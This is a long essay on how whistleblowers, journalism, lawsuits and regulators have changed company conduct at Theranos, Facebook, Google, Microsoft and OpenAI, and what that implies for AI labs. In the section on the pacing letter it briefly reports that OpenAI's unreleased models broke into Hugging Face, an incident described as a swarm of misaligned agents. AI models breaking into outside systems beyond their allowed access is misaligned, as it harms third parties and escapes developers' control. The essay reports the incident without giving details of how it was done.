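Both agencies had inspectors at Theranos before the Journal published its first story, so the story can't have sent them there. Cheung's complaint is a better explanation for the CMS visit, but it may not be the only one. CMS described the visit in its March letter as a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly a routine check. The inspectors presumably knew where to look from the complaint. The Journal also had some influence on the complaint, because Cheung went to CMS after Theranos had threatened her for talking to the Journal's reporter.

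Once the inspections were under way, reporters and regulators helped each other. The FDA released its inspection reports after The Arizona Republic and others requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Dark Daily. The Journal reported the main CMS findings a day before the agency's January letter, as Fortune (2016) noted. In March the paper learned the contents of a CMS report that hadn't been made public. Groden (2016) wrote in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* that, according to the report, 81 patients had received results from blood tests without adequate quality control over six months. Federal inspectors' findings were harder for Theranos to dismiss than the accounts of former employees, whom it could call confused or bitter.

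The inspectors didn't confirm everything the press had reported. In its reply to the audit, Theranos stressed that CMS had not found that it cheated on proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples from an outside body to show that their results are accurate. Shultz had complained to New York about this alleged cheating. The absence of a finding doesn't clear the company. The inspectors didn't need to prove Shultz's allegation, because they found enough other problems to close the laboratory.

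Raising concerns internally failed on its own, even though Shultz had a relative on the board. The board couldn't have resisted Holmes for long, since she held nearly all the shareholder votes and could have replaced the directors. Shultz's complaint to New York regulators produced no visible change in the next year. News stories alone would have driven away some customers and investors, but Walgreens stayed for eight months after the first story and left only when the sanctions were looming.

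CMS came closest to being enough on its own. Given Cheung's complaint and what the inspectors found, it might well have revoked Theranos's certificate even if the Journal had published nothing. The fraud cases depended more on the press, because investors first had to learn that Theranos had misled them, and most learned it from the Journal.

Theranos could not legally test patients' blood in its laboratory without that certificate, and AI labs have no equivalent. Under California's SB 53, a lab that breaks its own safety framework can pay the fine and keep selling its models. If a journalist and a whistleblower brought the state attorney general an equally strong case against an AI lab, the attorney general could impose only a much weaker penalty.

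### Facebook, from 2021

Haugen worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which studied election interference and the spread of false news. According to Il Post's *Cos'è successo dopo i Facebook Files* (2026), the company dissolved the team on 2 December 2020, and that evening she contacted Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. She left in May 2021 with about 21,000 internal documents.

Haugen and Horwitz later talked publicly about how they worked together (Hendrix, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*). His questions showed her what outsiders didn't understand, and she looked for documents that would answer them. She wanted a record detailed enough to be convincing without her. Her lawyers told her that Facebook would identify her anyway, so in August she decided to go public. She had expected the first story about six weeks after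 she left the company, but it took four months.

The Journal began its series in September 2021. One of the first articles reported internal research showing that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. On 27 September Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October and testified to the Senate on 5 October. According to Just Security, her lawyers also filed eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors about these problems.

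The pause came before Haugen's testimony, so the newspaper stories are the more likely cause. But more than 40 attorneys general had already asked Facebook to drop the project in May, and a Senate committee was about to question one of its executives about children's safety. The articles probably made an unpopular project impossible to defend that month. The pause changed only that particular decision, because Facebook kept defending the idea itself.

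#### From the articles to the settlement

A coalition of attorneys general opened an investigation later in 2021, following the Journal's reports (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In October 2023 dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, for designing its platforms to hook children and deceiving the public about the risks. In January 2024 Haugen said she had trouble imagining that Meta wouldn't settle.

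Juries decided two other cases first. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law, and the penalty was $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google to pay $1.8 million to a young woman and her mother.

The states' deception trial against Meta began on 18 August. Their main early witness was Arturo Béjar, a second whistleblower, who had worked on safety at the company for eight years. In 2021, Zuckerberg had publicly answered Haugen by denying that Meta put profit above safety. That denial became evidence in the trial when Béjar testified that it was "not an accurate statement", according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

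Meta settled on 26 August, and the judge approved the deal the same day. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main terms. For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day, block use between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and hide like counts. It must not make misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will check its compliance and can report concerns directly to the attorneys general.

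These commitments are binding, which puts them in the top grade of change. CyberInsider reports that most of them last ten years, though the time limit and the night block initially last five. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director and whistleblower, welcomed the product changes more than the money in *Statement on Meta’s Landmark Settlement with the US Government*. She pointed out that Meta had always disputed that its designs contributed to harm and had now accepted enforceable limits on many of them.

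Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, depending on whether companies such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Even the higher figure comes to only about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

#### How much came from Haugen

Lawyers have used Haugen's documents in more than 2,400 suits, by Il Post's count. The documents were prominent enough that jurors in a New Mexico trial asked whether they would see them, although Haugen didn't testify (Hughes, 2026, in *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying*).

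But the states also had evidence that Haugen could not have supplied. A day before the settlement, jurors heard that in recent years Instagram had shown content about eating disorders, suicide and violence to teenagers at a much higher rate than to adults, and that company lawyers had removed those figures from internal documents. MLex (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that the company had deliberately withheld information. Haugen had left five years earlier, and the states needed legal powers to obtain records like these.

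TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube face many of the same lawsuits as Meta, though no insider made a comparable leak from any of them. On this rough comparison, families and states would probably have sued Meta eventually without Haugen. Her documents seem to have brought the investigation forward, made Meta the first target, and given lawyers an idea of what to ask for. They may also have helped the cases against Meta's competitors by showing what kind of research such companies keep.

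Without the lawsuits, the articles would have produced only a paused project, a new company name and some safety features that Meta could weaken at any time. Béjar called such features "designed to fail" because users had to switch them on. Haugen would have had only her eight confidential complaints to the SEC if the articles had not been published, and those complaints do not seem to have led to any public enforcement action.

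Those complaints also gave Haugen some legal protection. *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* explains that SEC whistleblower rules covered what she told the commission and Congress, but not what she gave the Journal. Facebook could have sued her over the leak but never did. An insider planning to talk to a reporter may therefore have good reason to file a complaint even if the regulator looks unlikely to act.

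#### What the states left out

The settlement addresses only part of Haugen's complaint. She told Horwitz in 2022 that her disclosures weren't really about teenage mental health, and that she came forward because of the danger to people in poorer countries where Facebook is effectively the internet. She feared that failures to control incitement there could lead to millions of deaths. According to Il Post, almost nothing has changed in how Facebook's algorithm spreads disinformation and feeds political extremism. Even on children's safety, most of the experts Kliger (2026) interviewed thought the settlement's biggest omission was the algorithm that selects posts to keep people engaged, although users under 18 will be able to choose a feed without personal targeting.

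The attorneys general could sue to protect American children under laws against deceiving consumers and collecting children's data, but they had no obvious legal claim over violence in Myanmar or Ethiopia. An insider who goes public and then relies on an authority to act has to accept that it will pursue the complaints its laws cover, which may not be the ones that made the insider speak up. Similarly, someone who warns that a lab may lose control of its models could see a state sue the lab over misleading advertising instead.

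### Whether these cases prove much

People remember these disputes because they ended with a chief executive's resignation, a company's collapse and a settlement worth billions. Many other insiders have presumably talked to a reporter and filed a complaint without achieving anything, and few people have heard of them. Serious wrongdoing is also more likely to attract both reporters and regulators, so the use of both routes may partly be a sign that the organisation was already in deep trouble. Theranos's machines didn't work, and the company would probably have failed eventually whatever Shultz and Cheung had done.

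Facebook is a useful answer because for most of the period it looked like a failure. Anyone listing successful whistleblowers at the end of 2022 could have credited Haugen with only a paused app and some uncomfortable hearings. In June 2026, in an interview with Pascual (2026), *Frances Haugen*, she was still saying that things were worse than when she leaked the documents. In October, after the settlement, Cadwalladr (2026) wrote in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* that "less than nothing" had happened to hold the company to account. That claim is hard to reconcile with the court-approved settlement, which limits how Meta can design its products for children, but it's close to the truth about disinformation.

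At Facebook, combining public criticism with formal action won binding changes from a rich, thriving company whose founder controlled the votes, which neither the articles nor the SEC complaints had managed alone. The argument for combining routes therefore doesn't rest only on quick and complete victories. Still, three cases can't show how often this works. That would take studies that also count the failures.

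The delay is a bigger problem for critics of AI labs than it was for Facebook's critics, because AI products change faster. Almost five years passed between the Journal's first article and the settlement. Instagram was recognisably the same product throughout, whereas OpenAI hadn't yet released ChatGPT when the article appeared.

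## Whether changes won by public pressure last

Meta's settlement took almost five years, but most of its terms will last for ten. Public pressure usually gets results sooner. OpenAI, for example, amended its Pentagon contract within days. People who favour public pressure count a concession when the company makes it, while critics would rather wait several years, until reporters and most of the protesters have moved on, and then check whether the concession is still in place.

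Google is a useful long-term case because its staff objected to military AI work in 2018 and again in 2026, both times under chief executive Sundar Pichai.

### Google and the Pentagon

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and analyse objects in drone video. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that about 4,000 Google workers signed an internal petition against it in 2018 and at least 12 resigned. Google let its Maven contract expire in March 2019. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms.

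Staff pressure almost certainly led Google not to renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees at an internal meeting in June 2018 that the backlash had been terrible for the company, Gizmodo reported. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, but managers had expected the work to grow to about $250 million a year, according to leaked emails reported by The Intercept.

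The principles seem to have influenced at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so the principles may not have been decisive.

After that, Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. This didn't obviously break the pledge, since Google had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in other areas. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance. A blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason. By March 2026 Google was supplying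 the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work.

On 27 April 2026, Google staff sent CEO Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified Pentagon work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports more than 600 signatories. They also wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that includes employees to evaluate future military deals.

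The signatories' main argument was that Google can't see what users ask its models to do on classified networks, because the military isolates those networks from the public internet. If Google's contract banned mass surveillance and an analyst used the model to compile profiles of thousands of citizens, Google would have no log of the requests and no way to block them. The signatories concluded that Google could guarantee it had no part in such uses only by refusing all classified work.

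Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at about midday in Washington. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon.

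The timing probably reflects how late the letter was more than contempt for its signatories. Companies take time to negotiate an agreement like this, so the terms were presumably close to final before Pichai heard from the signatories. Managers had told DeepMind staff in January that more such deals were coming. A letter sent then would at least have reached Pichai while Google was still negotiating.

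Google's withdrawal from Project Maven changed a particular decision, and that change lasted. But Palantir took over the work, so the Pentagon didn't have to do without it. Google's AI principles changed its procedures. Their ban on weapons lasted six years and eight months, longer than many employees stay at a technology company, but Google had dropped it by the time it had a classified deal to sign.

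### What had changed by 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 |
| Rough share of the parent company's staff | 4–5% | 0.3% |
| Business at stake | A contract worth a few million dollars, with hopes of much more | A classified AI market worth tens of billions |
| Google's response | Let the contract expire and promised not to build weapons | Signed the agreement the same day |

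Staff had less bargaining power than in 2018, when Google was hiring quickly and its engineers could easily find work elsewhere. A dozen resignations then suggested that hundreds more might follow. Google's parent company announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, which made leaving riskier for an ordinary engineer. This explanation is weaker for AI researchers, whom every lab still wants. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the 2026 letter, as did senior DeepMind researchers, so management can't have thought that all the signatories were easy to replace.

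Google had also become less tolerant of protest. It dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. The Next Web reports that about a third of the signatories in 2026 asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation.

Competition and politics probably mattered more. OpenAI already had a classified agreement, so a refusal by Google would have sent business to a direct rival. The Pentagon had also just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on limits, and any executive reading the staff letter in April 2026 would have known that. Google suffered no comparable punishment when it left Maven.

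Google deleted its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain the deletion, though it may help explain the 2026 agreement. The best explanation for the deletion is competition, which is the reason Google gave, together with the money the Pentagon was by then prepared to spend on AI.

Google could drop its weapons pledge because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce its AI principles. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change but could do nothing more. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is binding, so it would be much harder to drop. If Google's pledge had been binding in the same way, the company would have had to negotiate with whoever could enforce it before bidding for classified work.

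### The walkout and the shareholder suits

Another dispute at Google led to both public pressure and formal action over the same grievance, so the two can be compared. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million when he left, although the company had found an allegation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. On 1 November about 20,000 employees walked out of Google's offices around the world.

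One demand from Google's employees was an end to forced arbitration, which requires employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of to court. Within a week, Google ended it for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. Employees kept campaigning, and in February 2019 Google extended the change to all disputes with its own employees. It didn't accept their demand for an employee representative on the board.

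In January 2019, shareholders including pension funds filed derivative suits against directors and executives of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They argued that the board had breached its duties by approving payments to executives accused of misconduct. In March 2019, an unredacted complaint in one of the suits revealed that Google had agreed to pay Amit Singhal, an executive, up to $45 million when he left after a harassment allegation.

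Alphabet settled in September 2020, and a California judge approved the settlement later that year. It went further than the changes won by the walkout, extending the end of forced arbitration for harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims to Alphabet's other companies. Alphabet also agreed to limit confidentiality terms that stopped employees from discussing misconduct, set up an advisory council on diversity and inclusion, and spend $310 million on such programmes over ten years. That averages $31 million a year for a company with revenue of more than $180 billion in 2020, so the new rules probably mattered more than the money.

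The suits took about 20 months to produce a settlement that partly extended a change the walkout had won in a week. But the settlement is binding, unlike Google's announcement after the walkout. The two routes were also connected, because shareholders and employees were reacting to the same newspaper story, and the walkout had made the payments much harder for directors to defend.

The change that employees won in November 2018 has nevertheless lasted, for reasons that have little to do with the settlement. Google gave up very little by keeping it, and rivals soon made the same change, including Facebook a day later. In March 2022 a federal law gave people with sexual harassment or assault claims the right to refuse arbitration whatever their contracts say, so Google can no longer reverse that part of its concession.

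A voluntary change can last when a company has little to gain from reversing it. Google could gain a lot of business by dropping its weapons pledge, but forcing harassment complaints back into arbitration would have brought it mostly bad publicity. Google also dropped another voluntary commitment in the week it deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025, when it told staff that it would stop setting targets for hiring from under-represented groups.

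The Maven protesters couldn't easily have sued as the shareholders did. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit have to show that directors harmed the company or broke a duty to it, and courts give directors wide freedom to decide which lawful contracts to accept. The shareholders could point to the payments to Rubin as a financial loss, but a profitable contract to analyse drone video would not have caused one.

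### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Public pressure can also end part of a contract already in force. Some Microsoft employees had campaigned since 2024 against the company's sales to the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a new review within days. Later that month protesters, including current employees, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage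 and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

The Guardian's investigation is the most likely cause of Microsoft's decision, which came seven weeks after the story. Employees had already protested for more than a year without getting this result. Smith credited the reporting and explained that Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from looking at what the unit had stored, while the journalists had sources who knew. Some of those sources, and some of the leaked documents, came from inside Microsoft. Insiders therefore helped bring about the decision, though perhaps more by talking to reporters than by occupying an office.

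Microsoft also had an existing policy to enforce once it had evidence, since its standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Google's signatories in 2026 worried that this kind of enforcement would become impossible. On an isolated network, neither the supplier nor its staff may ever learn that a customer has broken the terms.

The decision left Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military in place. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out soon after the August story and planned to store it with Amazon. Microsoft wrote the terms and can change them, as Google changed its principles. No outsider has a right to stop Microsoft from restoring the services, though doing so would be embarrassing.

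### A letter that management endorsed

At Google and Microsoft, staff wanted something that management initially didn't. The best-known employee letter of 2026 instead made a single request of the US government. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies asked the government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They argued that companies and countries might need more time, but that competition discouraged any of them from slowing down alone.

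The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, relays an estimate that almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The estimate is rough because its staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

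Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter on the day it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

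Management's support can't count as something the signatories won, because Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier. Comparing what Google wanted before the 2018 Maven petition with what it did afterwards helped show the petition's effect, but the same comparison shows little here because Anthropic wanted much the same thing before and after this letter.

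Signing was also safer than usual. About 24% of the first day's signatories were anonymous, compared with a third of those who signed the April letter at Google and about half of those who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. The comparison isn't exact because the letters drew on different mixes of companies, but the chief executive's signature very likely reassured people at Anthropic.

Even when signing a statement is safe, the signatures provide some information. A legislator who suspects that talk of losing control of AI is marketing now knows that hundreds of researchers at rival companies will sign a warning about it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

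Critics thought the letter asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, called it "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "may need". Mowshowitz partly agreed but argued that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right. The Maven petitioners asked Google to give up a specific contract, and everyone could see whether it did. An executive could endorse "Pacing the Frontier" without changing any plans, because it asks nothing of the companies.

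However, an endorsement may be useful later. OpenAI wrote that AI development may eventually accelerate so much that the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". If the company opposes a workable scheme for doing this, its employees can quote that sentence.

### The letter and the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier, on 21 July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The hack explains most of the companies' subsequent actions better than the letter does.

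After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said the breach had also forced the company to pause training. OpenAI took these steps in response to the breach itself, and it cited the breach when it slowed training again in August.

Amodei's case is less clear. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei wrote that he had been convinced by AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed to AI helping to build its successors, and by the Hugging Face incident, which he said showed what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He didn't list the letter as a reason, but he used its phrase and linked to it. The letter probably made such a call politically easier, since it gave executives a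 milder word than "pause" and evidence that staff across the industry would support them.

The hack may also have led some people to sign the letter on 28 July who wouldn't have signed two weeks earlier. The letter doesn't mention the hack, but Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the labs.

### What followed

The letter was addressed to the US government, so the government's response is the fairest test of it. Trump had already ordered a voluntary review of new models on 2 June (Michigan Public, 2026), and the signatories acknowledged that they were building on work under way. A week after the letter, the White House had no plans to publish the framework for those reviews (Fortune, 2026). In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter whose writers instead asked the labs for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because they thought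 AI was likely to move faster than governments.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

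The closest thing to an international effort was a channel for handling AI incidents that the US and China had agreed to set up the week before. It could help in an emergency, but it isn't a tool for slowing development, and no public evidence connects it to the letter. Trump also said on the day of the accord that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China: "Why would I want to do anything?"

The companies have done more than the government, mostly by taking steps that were not among the letter's requests. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with them by the end of November. It had also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. OpenAI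 had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it did so because of its own test results.

These are changes to procedure and to particular decisions. They have some value, because a six-week delay hurts a company in a close race, but the evidence that the letter caused them is weak. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, mention reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Such worries, about models that staff work with every day, seem more likely than a petition to Washington to delay a training run.

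On 2 December, the two journalists summarized the government's record as "no new laws, no real enforcement". By then, the White House had other complaints about the companies. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials and lawmakers were losing patience with AI leaders. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposed legislation as "regulatory capture", since big labs can afford to follow rules that start-ups can't.

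In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) partly sides with Sacks, favouring regulation but not trusting Amodei to design it. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current order would benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason for someone other than the labs to set the terms, but it doesn't make Amodei insincere, and a six-week delay that only Anthropic observes helps its rivals. Coordination among the labs also raises antitrust problems, which have already led to a lawsuit.

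In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the practices Anthropic wants rivals to copy "woefully inadequate". He also thinks the company speeds up the AI race by staying at the front of it.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps will be enough, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Until that happens, Anthropic's staff are in much the same position as Google's were after 2018, because they have no power to keep a promise they like in force. Anthropic could improve on this without waiting for Congress by writing the evaluators' access into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The state attorney general could then seek a penalty for a breach. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but it would have to do so in public.

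## Whether courts and regulators decide the substance of a complaint

An enforceable promise helps an insider only if someone with the power to enforce it decides whether the lab broke it. Most public complaints against AI labs haven't reached such a decision. Suppose a researcher left a lab in 2022 and now believes that it has abandoned the public purpose its founders set. The researcher would face five obstacles in suing the lab.

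1. Standing. A former employee probably lacks it and would need a state attorney general to sue.
2. The limitation period. If the lab made the decisive change in 2019 and the law allows three years, a lawsuit in 2024 may come too late however good the evidence is.
3. A law that covers the conduct. Releasing a model that frightens its own developers may be reckless without being illegal.
4. Proof. The documents showing what executives knew are inside the lab, and the researcher may never see them unless a judge orders the lab to hand them over.
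5. A remedy that changes what the lab does. A fine the lab can easily afford may change nothing.

Judges try to decide preliminary questions first, such as whether the plaintiff had a right to sue, because the answers can make weeks of evidence unnecessary. They can't always do this. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went through a three-week trial before it failed on the limitation period.

A complaint to a regulator avoids the standing problem, but the regulator often doesn't have to announce whether it will act.

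### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024.

Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The first was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk said he had funded a nonprofit to build open-source AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman broke those terms by moving its staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that the two men had profited from the breach. Musk also accused Microsoft, which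 invested $13 billion, of helping them.

Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman removed from the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Undoing the structure or removing Altman would have counted as the top grade of change.

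Musk had difficulty establishing standing, because a donor who keeps no legal interest in a gift can't sue over how the charity uses it. He had to show that his money came with conditions. His lawyers relied on text messages from 2015, in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years and Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." Altman later wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that none of this was specific enough to create a trust. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending, but she later let the claim go to trial.

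#### The former employees' brief

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, offered a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people who aren't parties to a case give the judge information or arguments. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had described the nonprofit's control as essential to the mission and had used it to recruit staff. They argued that giving up that control would violate the mission and betray people who had joined because of it.

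An amicus brief lets insiders present arguments to a court without having standing to sue. But they can't demand documents, insist on a ruling on their points, or appeal.

The brief doesn't appear to have changed anything. Twenty-four days after it, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general's reviews explain that better. The brief can't have affected the verdict, because the jurors never reached the question it addressed.

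#### The verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The nine jurors were there to advise the judge, who had the final say on both claims.

The limitation period for breach of charitable trust was three years, generally counted from when the plaintiff knew or should have known about the breach. Given when Musk filed, his claim was on time only if that period began after early August 2021. OpenAI argued that he was years too late, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment around the start of 2023. OpenAI asked the judge twice before the trial to end the case on this point. She refused both times because the two sides disagreed about the facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations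 that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. When the verdict came, the court was already hearing evidence on remedies from Musk's damages expert, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

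Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal is public. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the dispute over timing was factual and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

#### What the jury decided

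Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive and said Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them against a competitor.

Savitt is right that the jurors had to decide something about Musk's conduct, since they couldn't have found his claims late if they had accepted his account of when he learned of the breach. But the verdict form, described by The Decoder (2026), shows that they answered only the questions about timing. Savitt was wrong to add that the jury had found OpenAI to be a "mission-driven organization", because the jurors never reached that question, and Musk was equally wrong to treat his allegations as proven.

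The limitation period is a particular problem for insiders because labs tend to change gradually, and an insider who waits for overwhelming evidence may run out of time to sue. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the new company and capped investors' profits, so a judge might reasonably have told anyone who sued then that little had gone wrong. By 2023 the commercial side was enormous, but a jury could decide that an early donor should have seen this coming and sued sooner.

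California's attorney general has more time, because state law allows ten years to enforce a charitable trust. The state could in principle still bring a claim about events in 2019, but it is unlikely to because it accepted OpenAI's new structure in 2025.

Even if Musk had sued in time and won, the trial wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI was developing AI safely. Each side accused the other of neglecting safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence about it. She said there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". When jurors sent in questions about safety, she refused to let the lawyers respond.

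#### Delay, cost and disclosure

The federal case ran for 21 months without stopping OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed in October 2025. Goldman thought the verdict could clear the way for a stock market listing, so the lawsuit may have delayed one. But it doesn't seem to have frightened investors much, since OpenAI's valuation rose from about $500 billion that October to $852 billion at the time of the verdict.

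Neither side has published its legal bills, but they must have been more than an ordinary researcher could pay. Law360's report names 18 lawyers for Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft. Several of OpenAI's most senior people also had to prepare and testify.

The trial did more to inform the public than to help Musk. Much of what is known about Altman's dismissal and the Safety and Security Committee's delays comes from it. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also questioned him about his private journal, in which he had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. According to Musk's lawyers and the trial evidence, Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that later signed deals with OpenAI, including the energy firm Helion.

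Witnesses gave this information under oath, and outsiders have used it. Not For Private Gain drew on the testimony when it assessed OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general in September 2026. But nothing public shows that OpenAI changed a rule or a decision because of the testimony, so the lawsuit produced very little change.

#### The case against Musk

OpenAI says Musk, a competitor, used charity law for his own ends. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and that, when they refused, he stopped funding it, tried to fold it into his car company Tesla, and left. He sued only after ChatGPT had succeeded and he had founded a rival, xAI.

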